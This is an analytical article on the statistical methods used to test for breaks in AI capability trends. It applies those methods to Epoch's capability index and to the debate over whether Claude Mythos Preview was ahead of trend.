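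Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar results without reinitialising anything. They used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned the task, while at smaller sizes some never did. The point in training at which models learned it varied between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

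The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and the next, so the jump didn't come from scoring answers as right or wrong. Late in training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, about 0.7% of a full run, so "sudden" here means within roughly two billion tokens of text.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text just before the jump, but focused on the tokens needed for the task just after it. Copying the later attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance. In a separate experiment on artificial data, the researchers nudged the models' attention towards the right pattern from the start. This eliminated the long plateau before the jump, which was apparently the time needed to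 find the pattern. They caution that their language models had fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks were elementary.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten Pythia runs at each of the same five sizes on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of school science questions. Accuracy was largely consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training.

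Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two SDs from the mean. This rule could not have detected an even split. If five runs score 80% and five score 0%, every run is only about one SD from the mean. But they also plotted the spread of accuracies, where such a split would have been obvious, so their benchmark scores probably weren't bimodal in this way.

The two Pythia studies are compatible if a benchmark score is an average of many small abilities. Suppose a test depends equally on 100 abilities, and each run has an independent 50% chance of learning each one. The runs would split into successes and failures on any single ability, but their total scores would have an SD of only 5 points, so about 95% of runs would score between 40% and 60%. Two runs would also have learned different abilities. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models with different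 seeds had similar averages but often disagreed on individual questions, with agreement about halfway between chance and perfect. Such disagreement is expected under this explanation but doesn't prove it.

In larger models, results vary widely between runs on some measures and little on others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found that accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order stayed the same. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of one recipe averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tasks. But on a grammar benchmark, the estimated effect of a new training method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have got the direction of the effect wrong.

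Three runs, or even eight, are too few to tell two clusters from an ordinary wide spread. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a recipe fails 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all succeed, and 29 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### From small models to the frontier

The Qwen experiments come closest to modern language models, but they test relearning, which is narrower than learning from scratch. All the runs began with the same pretrained network and differed only in their last layers, so they shared almost everything the network had learned. The experiments show that scores can be bimodal across runs when a network relearns to use this knowledge in a multiple-choice test. With full training, scores might vary more, because the earlier layers would differ too, or less, because far more data might bring every run to the same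 result.

Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten full training runs of Llama-2-7B, but the saved copies aren't public. No one has published comparable repeats for any frontier model.

The small experiments suggest that larger models learn a fixed task more reliably, and a frontier model would presumably learn the format of MMLU on every run. But the tasks people cite as evidence of jumps are usually ones the previous model couldn't do. If chance also affects whether frontier models learn such tasks, another seed would be most likely to give a different result on these. Whether it does is unknown, and one successful run isn't enough to tell whether a training recipe works nearly every time.

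## Testing a series of systems for a break in trend

Nobody has trained a frontier model many times, so claims about sudden progress at the frontier rest mostly on one dated score per model. The natural test is to fit a line to the earlier scores and measure how far the new one falls from it. This requires deciding which systems belong in the series and estimating how far scores normally fall from the line.

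### Years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by how early the progress arrived:

years ahead = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

In its example, a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago and is now at 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. Because the measure subtracts the elapsed time, a quantity that stalls for a century and then makes exactly the expected progress at once doesn't count as a discontinuity.

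The researchers calculated the earlier rate from the first and last points of a period they chose, without fitting a line to the points in between. They treated growth as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. They kept the old rate after one discontinuity but started a new trend after two in a row.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. A researcher then judged separately whether each one was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. In 38 technological trends, AI Impacts found:

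| | All | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 in the bottom right corner. More than three quarters of the 88 were not robust, mostly because the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to make a point off the trend line surprising.

We can't infer from these numbers how common discontinuities are in general, because the researchers were looking for them. They offered a bounty for suggestions and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of the 38 trends, and they describe this result as something like an upper bound.

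The size of a discontinuity also depends heavily on the metric and the assumed curve. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster and fits the Royal Navy's ships well.

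Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 were in 16 trends that measured what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of ships. Two were in six trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day. This fits Christiano's expectation that jumps are rarer on measures that developers work hard to improve, though neither group of trends is a random sample.

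Neither of the two AI trends had a 10-year discontinuity. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the ImageNet image-labelling contest, which AlexNet, a neural network, famously won in 2012. The chess result is more informative, because ImageNet had only two years of contest data before AlexNet.

A threshold of 10 years is also very hard to reach in a fast-moving field. At 15 ECI points a year, GPT-5's successor would have had to score over 300, compared with GPT-5's 150. If time horizons double every four months, 10 years of progress is 30 doublings, which would take a model from 12-hour tasks to tasks of more than a million years. A system could be far enough ahead of its predecessors to alarm everyone and still fall far short of this threshold for a discontinuity.

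### Scatter around the line

The number of years ahead doesn't reflect how much scores normally vary around the trend. Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year, the last score was 145, exactly on the trend line, and a new system scores 168 half a year later. The gain of 23 points is worth about 1.5 years of progress but took only half a year, so the new system is about one year ahead.

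The line predicted 152.5, so the new score is 15.5 points above the trend. How unusual that is depends on the *residual SD*, the typical distance of the earlier scores from the line. The new score is nearly 8 SDs above the line if the residual SD is 2 points, but only about 2 SDs above it if the residual SD is 8 points. AI Impacts' measure gives one year in both cases, so the researcher has to distinguish them by judging robustness.

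Measuring a jump from the last system's score adds noise. If the last system had scored 8 points below the trend line, a new system exactly on the line would appear to be half a year ahead.

Even the count of SDs overstates the surprise, because the line itself is uncertain. A *prediction interval* allows for that. It extends on either side of the predicted score by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

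where s is the residual SD, n is the number of earlier scores, x₀ is the date of the new score and x̄ is the average of the earlier dates. The last term grows as the new date moves away from the earlier ones. For a 95% interval, the multiplier t is 1.96 if there are very many earlier scores, and larger if there are few, because a few scores give a poor estimate of s. The table shows the result for evenly spaced scores, with the new one coming next in line.

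| Earlier scores | Residual SD of 2 | Residual SD of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±14 | ±54 |
| 6 | ±8 | ±30 |
| 10 | ±6 | ±22 |
| 20 | ±5 | ±19 |
| Very many | ±4 | ±16 |

The surplus of 15.5 points lies outside every interval in the middle column and inside every interval in the right-hand column. With four earlier scores and an SD of 2, it is only just outside the middle-column interval, even though it equals almost 8 SDs. Many claims about new AI systems rest on about that few earlier scores.

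### A step up or a steeper slope

A series can depart from its trend in level or in slope. In a *level shift*, scores move up once and then continue at the old rate. In a *slope change*, they continue from the same level but at a new rate. The next table shows a series that had been rising by 15 points a year.

| Time after the break | No break | Level shift of 10 points | Slope doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
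| 4 months | +5 | +15 | +10 |
| 8 months | +10 | +20 | +20 |
| 2 years | +30 | +40 | +60 |

Someone whose only new score comes at eight months can't tell the two kinds of break apart, yet they imply very different forecasts. With several scores after the break, a regression can estimate both at once:

score = a + b × t + c × D + e × D × (t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the date of the break, and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The level shift is c, and the slope rises from b to b + e.

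Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest ECI record with a score of 174, above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. Astra had scored 167 about ten weeks before that newsletter. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, a seven-point gain would have taken half a year, so Fable 5.2 is at least three months ahead on AI Impacts' measure. More releases are needed to show whether the frontier has moved up once, is now climbing faster, or had one unusually good result.

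### Known dates and searched dates

If there is a reason to expect a break at a particular date, the standard method is the *Chow test*, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It compares one line through all the scores with two separate lines, one for each side of the date. Two lines always fit at least as well, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The measure of fit is the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared distances from the line:

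F = ((RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / 2) / (RSS of two lines / (n − 4))

The 2 is the number of parameters the second line adds, and the 4 is the total for both lines. Suppose there are 20 scores, and the RSS is 160 with one line and 100 with two. Then F = (60/2)/(100/16) = 4.8. If there were no break, F would be at least that large about 2% of the time, so the result is significant at the usual 5% level.

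That calculation is valid only if the date is chosen for reasons independent of the series. For example, the date could be September 2024, when the first reasoning models were released. Choosing a date because the chart seems to bend there makes the calculation invalid, since any noisy series will appear to bend somewhere.

Testing for a break at many dates raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the increase is smaller for them, but still large.

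The *sup-F test* deals with this by calculating F at every candidate date and comparing the largest value with a stricter cut-off. Researchers usually leave out about 15% of the series at each end, where one of the lines would have too few scores. For two lines and a long series, the standard cut-off is about 5.9, compared with 3.0 for a date fixed in advance. The F of 4.8 would therefore pass only if the date was fixed in advance.

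The standard cut-offs don't strictly apply to a short series plotted against time. A safer approach is to simulate thousands of series with no break, search each in the same way, and count how often the largest F exceeds the one from the real series.

The *Bai–Perron* method extends the search to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest total RSS, then tests whether one more break improves the fit enough. Each segment must contain a minimum number of scores, so with 17 scores and at least five per segment, the method can find at most two breaks.

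In their basic form, all of these tests also assume that each score's distance from the line is independent of the one before. This assumption fails when developers build on earlier systems, because a lucky discovery in one model can raise the scores of all its successors. Such a series drifts away from any straight line, and the tests will find "breaks" in it far more than 5% of the time. Comparing the newest step with earlier steps, instead of with a line, avoids part of the problem.

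### Slope ratios

Discussions of AI progress more often use a simpler approach. A researcher fits two straight pieces that meet at a hinge,

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

and divides the later slope, b + c, by the earlier one, b. A ratio of 2 means that progress doubled in speed.

Ho and colleagues tested how well this method detects accelerations. They simulated models and benchmarks, reconstructed the models' capabilities from the benchmark scores, searched for the best hinge in the frontier, and reported an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a real doubling of the slope within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series.

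Even if such an alarm never missed a real acceleration, it would multiply the odds of an acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation and say that better statistical methods could probably reduce the false alarms.

A ratio of slopes is also sensitive to errors in its denominator. If the later slope is 15 points a year and the earlier one is 8 give or take 2, the ratio could be from 1.5 to 2.5. If the earlier slope is close to zero, almost any later progress produces a large ratio.

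### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's claim that the ECI accelerated in April 2024 comes from a two-piece fit of this kind. Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It tried 5,000 dates for the hinge, leaving out the ends of the series, and 8 April 2024 fit best. It estimated the uncertainty by repeating the whole procedure on random resamples of the models.

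| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year before the hinge | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| ECI points a year after the hinge | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the hinge | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch AI compared the two-piece line with a single line using the AIC and BIC, two scores that improve with a closer fit and worsen with each added parameter. The two-piece line had the better AIC in 90% of resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. The published scores imply that the hinge reduced the RSS by about 40%. For a hinge at a date fixed in advance, a reduction that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

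However, the date of the hinge wasn't fixed in advance, and both scores penalise it as if it were an ordinary adjustable parameter. If the right penalty for the date were slightly more than double, the BIC would no longer favour the hinge. This test alone therefore provides moderate evidence. Ho and colleagues, using a slightly different dataset, also found a hinge in April 2024 and a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2 for reporting an acceleration.

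The record scores that Epoch AI published raise another question, which is what the frontier sped up from.

| Period | Frontier ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (Gopher) to March 2023 (GPT-4) | 104 to 126 | 17 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 126 to 127 | 1 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 127 to 154 | 17 |

The earlier slope of 8.3 averages a fast rise and a year in which the frontier hardly moved, so the acceleration of 2024 could be a return to the old pace. Splitting the earlier period this way has the same flaw as any split chosen after looking at the data, and the earliest scores are very uncertain (Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110). Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. That supports the claim that progress was faster after April 2024 than in the year before, but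 not that the new pace was unprecedented.

METR's time horizons also seem to have accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI puts that break in October, with an increase of 40%. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, fitted a two-piece line to METR's record-setting models and found that it had a better BIC than a single line. After a commenter doubted that the break date was stable, the poster refitted the line thousands of times, each time removing a random fifth of the models. Half the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% were in January 2023 or before.

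The author was puzzled that the METR series seemed to bend months before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The ECI hinge also comes before that release, and even the latest date in its 90% interval is in August. The two-piece fit may be the cause, because it forces the two lines to meet. Suppose the frontier was rising by 8 points a year, jumped by 5 points when reasoning models arrived and then rose by 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the new line meets the old one ten months before the jump. A fit that doesn't allow jumps will therefore tend to put the hinge too early.

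Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared a wider range of curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The eight curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. This method gives no advantage to a curve that is too flexible, because each curve is scored on data it hasn't been fitted to.

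On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep, so the 2024 break was probably a change in level as well as slope. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine the growth rate precisely. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models in June 2024.

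WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained for WeirdML's restrictive conditions, but notes that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate lean towards programming and maths, where computers can check answers automatically.

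Lewis suspects that the way benchmark makers choose their items produced the acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizons. If so, the agreement between the two adds little evidence. On balance, faster progress in programming and maths after 2024 is well supported, but the slope ratio could plausibly be from about 1.3 to 3, and it is unclear how far the speed-up extends beyond those fields.

### What a series of records leaves out

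Most of these tests use only the models that set a record, and the maximum of a population behaves differently from its average.

A frontier can rise even if systems aren't improving. If the scores of 149 models came from the same distribution, the first would be a record by default, the second would have a 1/2 chance of beating it, the third a 1/3 chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/149, which is between five and six. Epoch AI's frontier has 17 records, far more than that, so there was clearly real progress, but a few of the steps in any frontier may be luck.

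The frontier also depends on how many models developers release and how much their scores vary. The table shows the best model's expected score for different numbers of models and standard deviations, assuming scores are normally distributed. It starts from the releases of July 2026, which were twelve models with a mean ECI of about 155 and an SD of about 5.

| Models released | SD of 5 | SD of 7 |
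|---|---|---|
| 6 | 161.3 | 163.9 |
| 12 | 163.1 | 166.4 |
| 24 | 164.7 | 168.6 |

The best model in July actually scored 162. Doubling the number of releases from 12 to 24 adds 1.6 points, about six weeks of progress at the recent rate. Widening the SD from 5 to 7 adds 3.3 points, or nearly three months. The average model has not improved in either case. A wider spread could come from one developer pulling ahead or from several releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones. In the second case, the scores would no longer be normally distributed and the frontier might not rise.

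Records also preserve measurement errors. If a model with a true ECI of 150 happens to score 153, the frontier stays at 153 until another model scores higher. The record doesn't show progress made in the meantime, and when a new record comes, part of the apparent step is just the end of a false plateau.

Frequent releases can also distort a fitted line. Of the 17 ECI records, six came in the 28 months before the hinge and eleven in the 19 months after it. An ordinary fit weights every record equally, so the later period has more influence on the line. In its 2026 report, Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways: the records alone, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record, and two versions with a value for every day. Its broad conclusions were the same in all four, which is good evidence that the acceleration isn't just a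 side effect of counting records.

A break in the frontier's trend doesn't show which company sped up, or whether any did. If one company's models score 140 and gain 8 points a year, and another's score 134 and gain 16, the second company takes the lead after nine months and the frontier's slope doubles, although neither company has changed its pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models sped up and took over the frontier, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. On this account, the frontier's slope doubled because OpenAI's did, and a later break might be another company catching up with the same methods. Separate series for each company would test this, but they have even fewer data points than the frontier.

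### Do researchers fill in the curve?

Researchers' choices about what to publish may also make progress look smoother than it is. Ryan Greenblatt argues this about ImageNet in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*. The best ImageNet results improved steadily for years, although there were few important advances. One was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Removing it from modern networks would make them much worse, but the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

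Greenblatt's explanation is that researchers want to announce a record, so they tune a new method until it beats the old record and then stop. As a result, large and small advances both end up as small steps. If developers had other incentives, for example if they were investing huge sums and had reasons to push every method as far as it would go, the same advances might produce larger jumps. He grants that researchers probably behave differently when a method beats the record easily, as seems to have happened with residual networks.

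One commenter objects that error rates this low are a poor measure, because wrong labels limit how far they can fall and the important progress had moved to other tasks. That is a fair criticism of ImageNet, but it doesn't explain the batch normalisation result, where the improvement is tiny even in log-odds.

Others in the discussion accept that incentives add points to the curve but doubt that this matters much. One expects similar incentives before very advanced AI, with many people working hard for small gains on a fairly mature technology, which would make the smoothness of past benchmarks a reasonable guide. The reply is that researchers may not explore possible discoveries efficiently, so a simple idea with a large effect could still turn up late.

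If researchers stop tuning once they have a record, past scores will lie close to the trend line, so the residual SD will be small and the test's prediction intervals will be narrow. A lab that instead pushed a method to its limit could then score far outside the interval, even if its discovery was no more important than earlier ones. The smooth trend would also make forecasters too confident that the next step will be small.

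## Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview involved most of these problems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, because it was unusually good at attacking software. Within ten weeks, published estimates of how far ahead of the trend it was ranged from less than one month to seven months.

### Anthropic's own trend line

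Anthropic made its case in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The company introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic used only the Claude models that had set a new company record. It fitted a line with one break to their scores, trying each of the last three models before Mythos Preview as the break point. The slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where the break was placed.

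The earlier slope hardly changes with the choice of break, at 15.5 points a year with a break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 15.7 with a break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The later slope rises from 28.8 to 67.4 points a year when the break moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later segment contains only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released two months apart. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, takes its title from this slope, since two months at 4.3 times the earlier pace equal 8.6 months at the earlier pace.

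A slope through two models depends heavily on the time between them. In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher. The table shows how the same 8-point gain would have looked with other release dates.

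| Time between the two releases | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio | Months ahead of the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97 | 7.1 | 6 |
| 2 months (actual) | 48 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 3 months | 32 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 16 | 1.2 | 1 |

Anthropic's 4.3 came from a fitted line and earlier estimates of the scores. A delay of one month would have cut the slope ratio by a third, even though the model would have been the same. The number of months ahead is steadier, because each month of delay lowers it by only one. It also summarizes a single new model better, because it doesn't assume a lasting change of slope. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the steeper trend will continue.

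Anthropic calls the error bars on Mythos Preview's score quite large, but they may be too small. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and used the middle 95% of the results as the error bars. If an index were a plain average of 100 benchmark scores with an SD of 10 points, its SE would be 1 point. But averages of random sets of 80 from those 100 benchmarks would have an SD of only 0.5 points, because any two sets share most of their benchmarks. The AECI isn't a plain average, but unless Anthropic corrected for this overlap, the error bars are probably about half as wide as they should be.

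Resampling cannot account for benchmarks that were never on the list. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few help estimate its score precisely.

### Against every company's models

On the AECI chart, which contains only Anthropic's models, Point Estimate puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the trend. The newsletter then compared it with models from all companies, using Epoch AI's published code and the benchmarks found in both Epoch's index and Anthropic's system card. This gave an ECI of 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead.

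A second version replaced the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with the harder SWE-bench Pro and added some benchmarks that Epoch AI leaves out. The score rose to 161.5, two months ahead, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months. Without SWE-bench Pro, the score would have been 0.9 points lower, so that benchmark accounts for most of the difference between the two versions.

There were good reasons to drop SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend and its largest lead on any benchmark. Records there had barely moved for nearly a year, so even a modest gain counts as many months of progress. OpenAI had also found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved only the sound ones would score about 84%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. Anthropic denies that memorised solutions mainly explain the improvement,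 but Point Estimate finds this hard to reconcile with the faults and the long plateau. Anthropic's estimates of memorisation were even higher for SWE-bench Pro, so the two-month figure may have the same problem.

Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's AECI scores to Epoch's scale. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam found that Mythos Preview broke the Claude trend but not the industry trend, because Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead. Naam estimated its score on Epoch's scale at about 161. Point Estimate got the same number by fitting a line to the models that have scores on both scales, which put Mythos Preview 1.6 months ahead.

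Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks 161 is slightly too high. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic had mistakenly set the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, instead of the June release, and corrected this in the Opus 4.7 system card. The mistake can't affect the slope ratios, because a change of units cancels out when one slope is divided by another. A line fitted to the shared models would also correct for it, but Mythos Preview scored higher than any of those models, so the conversion has to extrapolate.

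Todd describes the two charts as a disagreement between two indices and suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own over many steps. One of his readers points out that both charts use the same Anthropic scores. Anthropic's chart and Naam's therefore differ mainly in which other models they include.

Epoch AI has not published an ECI for Mythos Preview, but its September 2026 data show how a score of 161 can support both views. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, which was 2.2 points below the trend for record-setting reasoning models. Mythos Preview's gain of about 6 points then has three parts:

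| Part of the gain | ECI points |
|---|---|
| Two months of ordinary progress | 2.4 |
| Catching up with the trend | 2.2 |
| Moving ahead of the trend | 1.5 |

Someone who follows only Claude counts the last two parts as a surprise, and someone who follows the industry counts only the last. A score of 161 is well inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new record-holder in early April, which runs from about 157 to 164. (Epoch AI fitted this trend with later models included, and the ECI changes slightly from one edition to the next, so the parts are approximate.)

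Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. Mowshowitz thinks it is, but still prefers to compare Claude with Claude. Earlier Claude models did worse on the ECI than their general quality would suggest, and Mythos Preview presumably has the same relative weaknesses. If it stopped lagging on the ECI despite them, forecasters should expect more from later Claude models. This argument is sound for forecasts about Anthropic, but whether AI as a whole suddenly became more capable depends on how Mythos Preview compares with the best model anyone had. Its lead over that model was small.

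Even that small lead depends on which date is used for the model. Point Estimate dated other models by their general release and Mythos Preview by its system card. Companies often show a model to selected customers weeks before general release, and OpenAI publicised results for o3 months before releasing it. Anthropic released its first Mythos-family model for general use, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. If Mythos Preview had come out that day with a score of 161, it would have been about a point below the trend.

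### Two estimates of its cyber abilities

On cybersecurity, the published estimates are further apart. Point Estimate converted the record scores on each benchmark to log-odds, fitted a trend to them, and took the median of the results. This put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI and put the model seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Point Estimate's 90th percentile is below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, so random error is unlikely to explain the difference.

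One reason is that several of the results Point Estimate used came from the early checkpoint, while Epoch AI's seven-month figure is for the stronger April version. The benchmarks also changed. Much of the lead in Epoch AI's index comes from four benchmarks, and two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were new. In both, a model receives a description of a real software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack.

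Point Estimate and Epoch AI also disagree about what can be concluded from CyberGym, an older benchmark where models must crash a program by using a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Point Estimate considers this the strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview's score is almost exactly on the trend. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. About 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and leading models already cause a crash more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. If many of the remaining failures come from unclear instructions, a much stronger model could not have scored much higher.

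The estimated lead also depends on how benchmark results are combined. If a model is 0, 0, 1, 8 and 10 months ahead on five benchmarks, its median lead is one month, and would still be one month if the two largest leads were even larger. A joint scale such as Epoch AI's gives those two benchmarks much more influence.

The estimates for GPT-5.5 don't involve two checkpoints, so they allow a rough check on how much each difference contributes. Point Estimate put GPT-5.5 1.4 months ahead and Epoch AI put it about three months ahead, so changing the benchmarks and the method added between one and two months. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, so Epoch AI would presumably have put it about three months ahead too. The later checkpoint would then account for roughly four of the six extra months, and the benchmarks and method for the other two.

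Epoch AI limits its conclusion to exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into an attack. It is less sure about finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were also searching much harder, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

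### The readings side by side

| Reading | Models on the trend line | Benchmarks | Version tested | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | record-setting Claude models | hundreds, mostly internal | Anthropic's own tests | 5 to 7 | none published |
| The same index, converted by Point Estimate | all companies | as above | as above | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |
| Point Estimate, Epoch's list | all companies | public, general | scores in the system card | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
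| Point Estimate, revised list | all companies | adds SWE-bench Pro and others | scores in the system card | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Point Estimate, cyber | all companies | cyber, mostly older | partly the early checkpoint | 0.75 | 90th percentile 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, cyber | all companies, since early 2025 | about 15, with newer and harder ones | April version | 7 | 3 to 13 |

The first two rows use the same scores, so they differ almost entirely because of the other models on the line. The three estimates of general ability against all companies are within a month of each other, which is reassuring, but they share many benchmarks, so they aren't independent.

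A model can be far ahead in exploit development but only slightly ahead in general ability. The readings don't show which mix of tasks should count as "general capability". If Todd is right that the AECI contains more agentic programming, someone who cares mainly about automating AI research might reasonably trust it more, but outsiders can't easily check it because it includes internal benchmarks.

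METR's time horizons could have provided an independent check on whether Mythos Preview was a jump. AECI scores had tracked these horizons very closely for earlier models, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used that relation to predict a 50% horizon of 40 hours for Mythos Preview and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. METR could not test the 50% prediction because the longest task in its suite took 30 hours. The suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and even two months of progress at the ordinary rate would have raised the horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 17 hours. METR therefore could not use the suite to distinguish a model on the trend from one far above it.

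### What later models scored

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. On the AECI, Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the old Claude line, which Anthropic considers within the error of the trend. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The slope calculation counts only models that set a record, so it excluded Opus 4.7, which was weaker than Mythos Preview. It also excluded Opus 4.8 in May, which Anthropic (2026) reported did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The fitted line therefore includes the jump but neither of the later models.

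Epoch AI's public scores put these models on one scale. The last column compares each model's score with the trend for record-setting reasoning models on its release date.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ECI | Points from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Point Estimate) | 7 April | 160.4 to 161.5 | +0.8 to +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | −3.9 |
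| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | −2.1 |
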